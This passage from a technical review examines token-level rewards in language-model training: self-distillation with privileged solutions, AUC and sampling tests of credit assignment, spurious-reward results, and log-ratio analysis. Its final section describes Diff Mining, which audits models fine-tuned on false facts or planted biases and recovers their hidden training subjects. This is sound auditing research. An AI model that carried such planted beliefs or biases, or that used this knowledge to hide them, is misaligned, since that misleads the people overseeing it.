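Conditioning on success gives "Subtract" and "Halve" the same score, because they succeed equally often. Conditioning on the worked solution penalises "Halve" more than the mistake. A worked solution that began by halving would presumably favour "Halve" instead. *One Teacher, Many Views* (Saadi and Wang, 2026) shows that, with real models, replacing one valid solution with another for the same problem and partial response can substantially change the teacher's probabilities.

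Adding up the token rewards of correct responses tests whether a hinted model behaves like the student conditioned on success. If it does, the total for every correct response must equal ln(1 / P(success)), which is never negative and is 0.693 for a problem that the student solves half the time. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves more generally that, when the conditioning is exact, the average log-ratio equals the information that the outcome provides about the action, which cannot be negative.

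Nguyen and colleagues found negative totals in more than 99% of the correct responses they examined in mathematics. Part of this may come from their scoring model, which was an earlier version of the one that wrote the responses. But the total can be negative even when the hint helps. They show that, for a fixed hint, the average total over correct responses is

ln(hinted model's success rate / student's success rate) − KL

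where the KL divergence compares the student's correct responses with the hinted model's. If the hint raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.9, the first term is 0.588. A KL of 5 would then make the average −4.4. Over a thousand tokens, that is a difference in wording of only 0.005 per token.

### A test on competition mathematics

Nguyen and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025. Another language model read each response, the reference solution and the checker's verdict, then wrote a helpful explanation and a plausible but incorrect one. Each token's score was its log-probability given the helpful explanation minus its log-probability given the incorrect one, so the score's form matched the ratio of success to failure in Bayes' rule.

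The average score of a response distinguished correct from incorrect responses with an AUC of 0.505, which is about chance, and 0.474 after adjusting for response length. The explanations contained useful information that the likelihood score did not capture, since a language model acting as a judge picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases.

The wording of the explanations may be one reason. Some of the numbers in the helpful explanations were hidden to stop the model from copying answers, and these explanations often included formatting advice. The incorrect explanations stated specific wrong numbers. The score could therefore reflect these differences as well as the mathematics.

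Another possible problem is that each explanation used as feedback described the response being scored. Suppose a model writes either 0 or 1, the feedback repeats whatever it wrote, and the score measures agreement with the feedback. Both responses then get a perfect score, so the score can't be used to tell which is better. Nguyen and colleagues therefore tried scoring each response with feedback on a different response to the same problem. With feedback on the same response, the AUC in this comparison was 0.588. With feedback on other responses, it was 0.512 for one type of explanation and 0.416 for another, although the 0.416 rose to 0.587 when they compared only responses to the same problem. Changing the source of the feedback did not produce a reliable score.

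They then added the score to the usual outcome advantage in five ways. Accuracy is the average over four responses to each AIME problem.

| Use of the token score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None, outcome advantage only | 64.2 |
| Added, with less weight where the model is confident | 33.9 |
| Added, with extreme scores clipped | 27.5 |
| Added, with both changes | 30.0 |
| Combined with a full KL penalty | 24.2 |
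| Combined with a partial KL penalty | 25.0 |

Each result comes from a single training run, but the gaps of 30 to 40 points are far larger than the uncertainty from the small number of problems. Unfinished answers can't explain the lower accuracy of the models trained with token scores, because at most 4.2% of their responses hit the length limit, compared with 23.3% for the outcome-only model. The models trained with token scores may have learned to stop reasoning too early.

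In a separate run, the tenth of tokens where the model was most uncertain accounted for 57–71% of the total absolute token advantage. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) found similar concentration with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, where 3.08% of tokens made up 51.78% of the total absolute score. Concentration alone is not a fault, because a token that is already almost certain has little room to become more probable. In the AIME experiment, however, the score gave uncertain positions large weights without distinguishing better choices from worse ones.

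### A test on biology questions

The same check gave a very different result with Qwen3-8B on biology questions from SciKnowEval, a science benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues trained the model with SDPO, using a sentence stating the correct answer as the only privileged context. They ran the experiment with and without thinking mode, in which the model writes a long chain of reasoning before answering.

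| Thinking mode | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 31.50 | 58.25 | 0.924 |
| On | 26.25 | 54.25 | 0.813 |

Nguyen and colleagues suggest using the AUC as a screening test before training, because the score that separated correct from incorrect responses was also the one that worked. Two settings are few for such a rule, and these two differ in much more than the AUC:

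- The models, subjects and training methods were different.
- The mathematics score compared two explanations, while the biology score compared a prompt with the answer to one without it.
- The biology context revealed the answer, while the helpful explanations in mathematics hid some of the numbers.

The last difference could account for much of the higher AUC. A model given the correct answer will assign a higher probability to the final line of a correct response and a lower probability to that of an incorrect one. A few tokens at the end could then separate the two groups even if the score carried no information about the reasoning before them.

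The biology experiment also included no training run with outcome rewards alone, so the gains of 26.8 and 28.0 points don't show that the token score helped more than a plain outcome reward would have. Hübotter and colleagues made this comparison on SciKnowEval biology with the same model. SDPO was ahead of GRPO after one hour of training, by 50.6% to 35.1%, but behind after five hours, by 56.8% to 59.9%. The token score seems to have made learning faster here without improving the final result.

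### Solutions to other problems

If self-distillation works by transferring knowledge of the solution, a solution to a different problem should not help. Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, tested this by giving the teacher a worked solution to a different mathematics problem and telling it that the example was neither a solution nor a hint for the current problem. The student's prompt, the loss and the rest of the training stayed the same. The table shows average accuracy on the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025 mathematics competitions.

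| Model | Before training (%) | Solution to the same problem (%) | Solution to another problem (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.9 | 40.5 | 41.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 18.7 | 23.1 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.4 | 31.1 | 41.4 |

Solutions to other problems worked at least as well on average with all three models, and much better with the largest. These solutions contain no information about which of the student's steps are right, so knowledge of the answer cannot explain the gains. The teacher's behaviour must have changed in some more general way that the student benefited from copying.

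Further runs with Qwen3-4B narrowed down what the context has to contain.

| Teacher's extra context | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.8 |
| Final answer to the same problem | 15.3 |
| One algebra solution for every problem | 28.5 |
| The same algebra solution with an error | 29.6 |
| A longer version of the algebra solution | 26.0 |
| A worked example of 1 + 1 | 4.3 |
| Solutions to physics problems | 15.9 |

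An algebra solution with a wrong answer worked as well as the correct one. The physics examples and the trivial sum left the model worse than before training, and the model trained with the trivial sum wrote responses about three times as long. Ichihara and colleagues ran each condition once, so the differences between the successful contexts may be due to chance.

With no extra context, training lowered accuracy from 18.7% to 0.8%. If the teacher and student had identical prompts, every token reward would be zero at the start and training should change almost nothing. Something else in the set-up, perhaps a difference in the instructions, must therefore have caused the drop. A worked solution may help partly by preventing it.

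Giving only the final answer as context also lowered accuracy here, although the biology experiment used no other context. The training loss may matter as much as the context. *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026), which uses a preference-based objective instead of the usual distribution matching, found almost no difference between contexts. With Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024, accuracy was 77.3% with full solutions, 76.8% with answers alone and 76.9% with noisy reasoning and the right answer.

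Harne, Karkar and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Privileged, but Biased* (2026). According to a summary by Nguyen and colleagues, the teacher's probabilities followed the reference solution more closely than they followed correctness, and much of the training signal fell on punctuation and stopwords (common words such as "the" and "of"). The average loss per token was the same for correct and incorrect responses.

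### Penalties for reconsidering

A student model may need to stop and check its work, which a teacher given the solution has little reason to do. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five Qwen3 and OLMo thinking models to learn from such a teacher on mathematics problems. In testing, they allowed up to 38,912 tokens per response. Average accuracy on the same three competitions fell for all five models, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

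To separate the effect of the privileged context from that of distillation, they also trained Qwen3-1.7B with the larger Qwen3-8B as its teacher.

| Teacher for Qwen3-1.7B | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No distillation | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-8B with the solution | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B with the solution | 30.8 |

The larger teacher helped when it wasn't shown the solution, but results declined when it was. All the training responses were limited to 4,096 tokens, so short training responses alone can't explain the decline.

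Kaur and colleagues trace the harm to positions where several continuations are plausible. They call a position a fork if the teacher gives its most probable token a probability below 0.25. Showing Qwen3-4B the full solution reduced the median share of forks in its thinking responses from about 8.3% to 3.5%. In an instruction-tuned model, which answers without long deliberation, the share stayed near 6%. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" had positive token rewards under an ordinary teacher but negative ones when the teacher had the solution. After training, the students used fewer of these words, even relative to response length.

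An invented example shows how the sign can reverse. Suppose a student has made an error and succeeds 10% of the time if it carries on, but 40% of the time if it writes "Wait". It writes "Wait" with probability 0.2, so its overall chance of success is 16%. Conditioning on success would give "Wait" a score of ln(0.40 / 0.16), or +0.916. If the model with the solution gives "Wait" a probability of 0.05, the score for "Wait" is ln(0.05 / 0.20), or −1.386.

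Shorter reasoning can be as accurate as longer reasoning, or more so. In a chemistry example from Hübotter and colleagues, a model trained with GRPO used 5,549 tokens, wrote "Wait" 25 times and answered incorrectly, while one trained with SDPO answered correctly in 764 tokens. In Kaur and colleagues' tests, self-distillation also matched or improved accuracy when responses were limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. It reduced accuracy at limits of 32,000 tokens and above, where the original models could use the extra space to find and correct their errors.

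The harm also depended on whether the training responses included thinking. When Kaur and colleagues turned thinking off during training and on again for testing, Qwen3-4B scored 59.0%, compared with 59.1% originally. With thinking on throughout, its accuracy fell to 53.2%. In a similar test, *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) found that training without thinking raised average accuracy on five competition benchmarks from 62.5% to 64.8% when the model could think at test time, but lowered it from 18.4% to 17.5% when it could not.

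Kaur and colleagues found that students learned to write short responses like the teacher's more reliably than they learned to write correct ones. The teacher's responses could be both short and correct because it was given the solution. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* describes a more obvious form of this problem, in which students referred to "the given solution" even though they were given only the question.

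### Using the score only for the size of an update

One way to limit the damage is to let the checker determine whether each token becomes more or less probable, and use the privileged score only to determine by how much. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) weights each token's share of the outcome advantage in this way. If the weights are positive and average 1 over a response, the token's advantage is

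outcome advantage × weight

Every token in a correct response then gets a positive advantage if the outcome advantage is positive. "Halve" and "Wait" could no longer get a penalty in a correct solution. But a wrong token such as "14" would also gain probability whenever the model corrected it later, as happens with outcome rewards alone.

Nguyen and colleagues show that such weights can still distort learning. Suppose a response contains two independent choices that affect the outcome equally, and each should receive an average update of 0.125. With weights of 1.9 and 0.1, the updates become 0.2375 and 0.0125. Both updates have the right direction, but the model hardly learns from the second choice.

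Their AIME results also suggest that a correct sign is not enough. The three versions that added the token score to the outcome advantage prevented the score from reversing the advantage's sign, but they reached only 27.5–33.9%. Unlike multiplying by weights that average 1, adding a score can change the total advantage of a response, so these experiments don't rule out the multiplicative version. They do show that a poor score can do serious harm without reversing the sign of any token's advantage.

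Other methods change the privileged context so that the teacher depends less on one solution. Saadi and Wang average the teacher's probabilities over several partial views of the reference solution, and report consistent improvements over using the full solution. *Learning from Own Solutions* (Shan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the model score its responses with its own solutions as context, then weights the outcome advantage by the result. This should reduce penalties for valid methods that the student uses but a reference solution doesn't.

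A review, *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), describes three more approaches. Purified OPSD has a second teacher read the answer without the question, and removes the part of the signal that this teacher would also produce. DemoPSD ignores the teacher at tokens where the teacher and student disagree strongly, on the assumption that the privileged context has influenced the teacher too much there. This could also discard the most useful corrections, since a confident mistake by the student would produce the same disagreement. The third approach gives the teacher a list of criteria for a good answer instead of a solution. This preserves more variety in the student's responses, but the accuracy gains are very modest, and criteria written by people work far better than those generated by a model.

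## How to test what a token reward measures

A token reward measures a token's contribution if it equals the token's action value after suitable shifting and rescaling. Nobody can observe action values directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. A poor token reward can pass some of these tests, and a good one can fail others.

### The condition for a correct score

Nguyen and colleagues express the requirement as an equation. At each state s, the score d of every possible next token a must satisfy

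d(s, a) = ω₀(s) + ω₁(s) × Q(s, a)

Q is the action value under the policy that will finish the response, ω₀ is an offset, and ω₁ is a positive scale. The offset and scale can differ between states but must be the same for every token in a given state. An advantage meets this condition with a scale of 1 and an offset equal to the negative of the state's value.

Ranking the tokens correctly is not enough. In the earlier example, with action values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4, training on the score would encourage shifting probability between actions without increasing the expected action value.

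Even the exact ratio from Bayes' rule fails the condition, because it measures log-odds. If three tokens succeed 50%, 90% and 99% of the time, their log-odds are 0, 2.197 and 4.595, so the step from 90% to 99% is slightly larger in log-odds than the step from 50% to 90%. With only two candidate tokens, any score that puts them in the right order meets the condition, so a test needs at least three tokens to detect this distortion.

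Like subtracting a position's value, the offset is harmless in training. The scale acts as a weight, so a state with a scale of 10 has ten times the influence of a state with a scale of 1. A score can therefore meet the condition at every state and still distribute learning badly across a response.

### Ranking whole responses

The easiest test is to add up the token rewards in each response and check whether the better response has the higher total. RewardBench works this way, as do the experiments in which a reward model picks one of several solutions. Passing the test shows that the totals are informative but reveals little about the individual token rewards. In the tree example, three policies gave the compared responses the same difference in total reward but divided the credit differently among the tokens. Reward shaping can also change token rewards without changing any comparison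 between responses.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, compared a language model's scores with human ratings. Their method aims to write statements that people with different opinions can accept, and it scores text using a language model prompted with each person's opinion. They checked the scores against data from 42 people who had described their views on abortion and rated five statements. The model's average log-probability for a statement correlated better with a person's rating when the prompt contained more of that person's opinion, but the correlation was still fairly low when the prompt contained the full opinion.

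### Separating right answers from wrong ones

A second common test measures how well the average token score separates correct rollouts from incorrect ones, usually by AUC. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a reward that fails this test must also be inaccurate at the token level, because accurate token credit must add up to accurate credit for the response.

The argument is sound for true advantages. A token's action value is the value of the state it leads to, so the intermediate values cancel, and the advantages in a response add up to

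outcome − value of the prompt

On a problem that the policy solves half the time, the total is +0.5 for every correct response and −0.5 for every incorrect one. On any problem that the policy solves only some of the time, correct responses have positive totals and incorrect ones have negative totals. The AUC is therefore exactly 1, even when the test mixes problems or divides each total by the response's length. Multiplying every advantage by one common scale doesn't change the AUC.

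The argument fails for raw scores, which can have a different offset in each state. Suppose a model answers an easy problem and a hard one, each requiring one choice between two equally probable tokens. The scale is 1 for both, but the offset is −1 for the easy problem and 0 for the hard one. The centred score in the last column is the raw score minus the policy's average score in that state.

| Problem | Token | Action value | Raw score | Centred score |
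|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Easy | B | 0.7 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Hard | C | 0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| Hard | D | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The raw scores meet the affine condition exactly and rank the tokens correctly within each problem. But a response with token A, which succeeds 90% of the time, scores lower than a response with token D, which succeeds 10% of the time. If no other token affects the score and both problems have the same number of responses, the AUC is 0.25, much worse than chance. Centring the scores raises the AUC to 0.60. It would reach 1 if the later tokens, which determine the outcome, also had exact centred scores.

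Comparing only responses to the same problem would prevent the reversal in this example, but offsets can also vary within a response. When a score compares a model with and without a hint, its average over the policy's tokens at each position is the negative of a KL divergence. The raw total therefore tends to fall wherever the hint changes the predictions substantially, whatever the reason. In Nguyen and colleagues' mathematics experiment, the average raw score was negative for both correct responses (−0.033) and incorrect ones (−0.050).

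Their near-chance AUC in mathematics came from centred scores, so offsets are unlikely to be the main cause. But they also limited the size of each score after centring, which can reintroduce a small offset. The scale may also have varied between states. The result is strong evidence against that score, but it does not prove that the score ranks tokens wrongly. In their biology experiment without thinking mode, centring lowered the AUC from 0.924 to 0.751, so part of the original separation came from differences between states rather than the choice of token.

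A score that separates correct from incorrect responses well may still be unable to judge individual steps, because a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. Using the language model Claude as the judge, *Beyond Correctness* (2025) found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of the correct responses among 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A score that penalised those flaws could have a lower AUC than one that ignored them.

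A test that compares responses to the same problem also has to leave out any group whose responses all have the same outcome, since there is nothing to compare. Such groups made up 41.3% of the total at the start of training in *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* (2026).

### Estimating action values by sampling

A more direct test is to label single tokens much as Math-Shepherd labels steps. A researcher inserts a candidate token, lets the policy finish the response many times, and compares the token's score with the share of continuations that succeed. VinePPO, a reinforcement learning method described in *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), uses similar estimates in training. Sampling eight continuations at each position of a 1,000-token response requires 8,000 continuations.

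The estimates are also imprecise. With a success rate near 50%, eight continuations give a standard error of 0.18. To detect a difference of 0.05 between two tokens at two standard errors, a researcher needs about 800 continuations of each. Pooling many positions takes less compute, because the researcher only needs to check whether tokens that score higher than their alternatives lead to success more often on average.

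Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured another source of error. Researchers usually resume a response by feeding the text to the model again. The probabilities can then differ slightly from those in the original run, because rounding depends on how the software groups its calculations. A tiny difference can change one sampled token, which can then change the rest of the continuation.

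Matteson tested positions in school mathematics solutions where the two most probable tokens were close in probability. At each position, the experiment compared the success rates of the sampled token and its best alternative, using four continuations of each. It then repeated the comparison twice, once from the model's saved internal state and once after feeding in the text afresh. The table shows how often the estimated effect changed between positive, zero and negative, among positions where at least one run gave a nonzero estimate.

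| Model | Changed on an identical repeat (%) | Changed after feeding in the text again (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after GRPO | 9.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with consistent rounding | 0 | 0 |

Most of these changes were to or from zero. For the first model, feeding in the text again switched the effect between positive and negative in only 3.9% of cases. The errors also averaged nearly zero, so conclusions based on many tokens are fairly safe.

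Lists of individually important tokens are less reliable. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, only 68% of the tokens on either list were on both. An identical repeat gave 84% overlap. Software that rounds consistently removes this disagreement, but a sample of four continuations is still inaccurate, and using the same random seeds reproduces the same sampling error.

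What the test measures also depends on the instructions for the continuations. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) samples eight continuations at the end of each step, but tells the student to stop reasoning and give its final answer. This measures whether the answer already follows from the text so far. A step such as "Wait", which helps only if the student goes on to correct an error, would therefore get little credit.

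*Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) bans a vocabulary token throughout a benchmark and measures the change in accuracy. It counts a token as important if accuracy falls by at least one percentage point. This shows whether accuracy depends on the token in general, but not whether any particular use of it was a good choice. A model may also replace a banned word with a synonym, which would hide the importance of the idea it expresses.

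### Planting an error

Researchers can also change a known word and see where the score changes, as Rafailov and colleagues did with the salary in their job-offer summary. In a numerical version of this test, Blair and Larson gave Llama 3.1 8B a user profile, such as "morning", and computed the log-ratio of each token's probability with the profile to its probability with an empty one. They did this for two versions of a sentence, one about having spaghetti and the other about having pancakes, and measured how much the log-ratio changed at each position.

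The largest change was at the altered word, 4.26 standard deviations above the average for the text. In the other examples, the figure was 2.69 for swapping "chicken" for "tofu" under a vegetarian profile, and 2.09 for swapping "less" for "more" before "strict" under a profile favouring gun control.

This shows that the effect of the change did not spread widely over later words, but the test is biased towards this result. Every token before the first altered word has the same preceding text in both versions, so its score cannot change. The measure also ignores sign, so a score could pass even if it were higher when breakfast is spaghetti. Blair and Larson's search for consensus statements uses log-probabilities without the reference model, so it does not use the score they tested.

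*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) gives a similar example with an error the model made itself. Only the selected column was wrong in a database query, and the method penalized mainly the column names. The method compares the model's predictions with and without feedback from a checker, so the feedback can help locate the error. This one example doesn't show how often the method finds errors that the feedback describes only vaguely.

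Tests on naturally occurring errors need labels for individual tokens. *AVSD* (2026) avoids labeling tokens by taking the 20 largest scores in each incorrect response and counting every positive one as a scoring error. But an incorrect response can contain good choices. In the equation example, a model might write "2x = 8", where "8" has an advantage of +0.24, and then conclude that x = 6. If this second choice always leads to failure, its advantage is −0.90. The two advantages add up to −0.66, as they should for a failed response that started from a value of 0.66. Even a score that exactly matched the advantage would be positive at "8", and the *AVSD* test would count it as an error.

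### Changing the wording but not the meaning

Two wordings of a step must have the same total advantage if they start from the same state and leave the policy with the same chance of success. "Subtract 3 from both sides" and "take 3 away from each side" should therefore receive equal total credit, even though their tokens don't correspond. In equivalent tests on whole responses, paraphrasing has often made implicit rewards less accurate.

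A score that never changes would pass this test, so researchers also need edits that change the meaning by altering as few words as possible. The score should change more for "subtract 4" than for a harmless paraphrase. It would also be sensible to sample continuations from the policy to check that the paraphrase is harmless, since a policy may continue differently after an unfamiliar phrase.

A score that depends on a hint needs a similar control for the hint. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) rescores the same response under two hints, one designed to correspond to the credit GRPO would give a correct answer and the other to the credit it would give an incorrect answer. If both hints raise or lower the scores of the same tokens by similar amounts, that shared change is not evidence of which answer is right.

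### Benchmarks with marked tokens

In 2024, Zhou and colleagues had no benchmark for token rewards. ProcessBench marks whole steps, which can contain dozens of tokens. Two newer datasets mark errors in individual tokens.

*onPanda* (2026) introduces Panda-CVL, a benchmark in which people mark the first place where a response needs correcting and supply a replacement. It tests whether language models can make the same correction, but its labels could also be used to test a token reward. The reward should be low at the marked position and higher for the replacement than for the original.

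*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses four language models to propose the erroneous token in a failed response. The looser of its two matching rules counts proposals up to three tokens apart as agreement. People checked the cases where at least two models agreed and approved most of them. But this procedure excludes errors the models disagree on, which may also be the hardest for a token reward to find.

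Comparing token rewards with errors marked by people tests agreement with human judgement, which can differ from action values. An error that the policy nearly always corrects later has an advantage close to zero. The decisive choice may also come before the first visible error, as when a student starts to treat melting ice cubes as an arithmetic problem.

### Why better training results are weak evidence

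Most papers on token rewards support them by showing that training with them improves accuracy. This evidence can be misleading, because accuracy can also rise when rewards are random. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO using randomly assigned rewards, and accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 points. It rose by 29.1 points when the rewards depended on the correct answer.

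A later version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes the effect to clipping, the rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. Suppose the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability. A token with a probability of 0.9 can rise by a factor of at most 1.11 before it reaches 1, so clipping can limit its fall but never its rise. Random updates could then favour whatever the model already tends to do, which for this model included a useful style of reasoning in code.

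Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that the model had already seen the test problems, and finds that only correct rewards gave steady gains on newly generated calculations. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also concludes that random rewards activate memorised answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that its training data did not overlap with the model's, and argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the entropy of the policy.

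*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. One piece of evidence for memorisation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with only 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. The gains from random rewards also largely disappeared on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo models improved little or became worse. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of task.

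Prompting alone, without any reward, produced a large part of the improvement. A follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found a meaningless prompt that raised the same model's MATH-500 accuracy by 19.4%. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding one worked example to the prompt raised the model's accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a method claimed to improve reasoning should at least beat such simple prompting.

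These experiments concern rewards for whole responses, but two earlier results suggest that token rewards can also improve training for reasons unrelated to credit assignment. SDPO still beat GRPO when every token in a response received the same average reward, and most of PRIME's small gain with REINFORCE came from a term that was the same for every token.

A useful control would be to shuffle the token scores within each response. This keeps their total and range but breaks any link between the scores and particular token choices. If the original scores work no better than the shuffled ones, their placement did not matter.

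A token reward could outperform shuffled scores for a simpler reason than assigning credit correctly, such as concentrating updates where the model is uncertain. In *When and Where to Trust the Teacher*, 82.4% of the gaps in the top tenth by size fell in the quarter of positions with the highest entropy. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) warns that entropy can be high at stylistic words that hardly affect correctness. A comparison with training that uses weights based on entropy alone would show whether the log-ratio adds anything.

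Poor training results don't prove that a score is wrong either. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) studies LoRA, which freezes the original network and trains small added matrices. With LoRA, the log-ratios between the trained model and its reference can be tiny and nearly equal. Converting their sizes into weights that add up to 1 may give every token the same weight or magnify meaningless differences. A method that fails with LoRA might therefore work when training can change the whole network.

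### The ratio as a record of training

A simpler reading of the log-ratio is that it records what training changed. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way. The method runs a fine-tuned model and its original version on ordinary web text. At each position it finds the vocabulary tokens whose logits increased most, then counts which of these tokens appear most often across all positions.

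At any one position, the difference in logits equals the difference in log-probabilities plus a constant, so the tokens that Diff Mining selects there are the ones with the highest token rewards. Counting how often it selects each token shows which tokens have high implicit rewards across many contexts, including those unrelated to the training.

Kocher and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. A version of the method that groups tokens that occur together found one group about baking, in English and Chinese, and another about code and scripts. A third group consisted almost entirely of fragments of capitalized words from the headings of the training documents. On models with planted biases, the method found tokens related to about a third of the biases without searching for any of them.

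The method also worked when the training data contained twice as much ordinary text as text about the hidden subject. At every mixture tested, it found more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on hidden representations. An AI agent trying to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning also did better when it had the list of tokens.

In these cases, a high token reward is unrelated to whether the token is a good choice. The facts were false, the capitals were a by-product of formatting, and "cake" gains probability in passages where it would make no sense. Preference labels and answer checks are better training targets than false facts, but training on them can still change style and format, and the log-ratio includes those changes too.

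By definition, the ratio measures how much training changed a token's probability, so a test should check how closely those changes follow action values. Sampled continuations would be most informative where the two are likely to differ, such as at line breaks and stock phrases with large token rewards, and at mistakes that training left about as probable as before.
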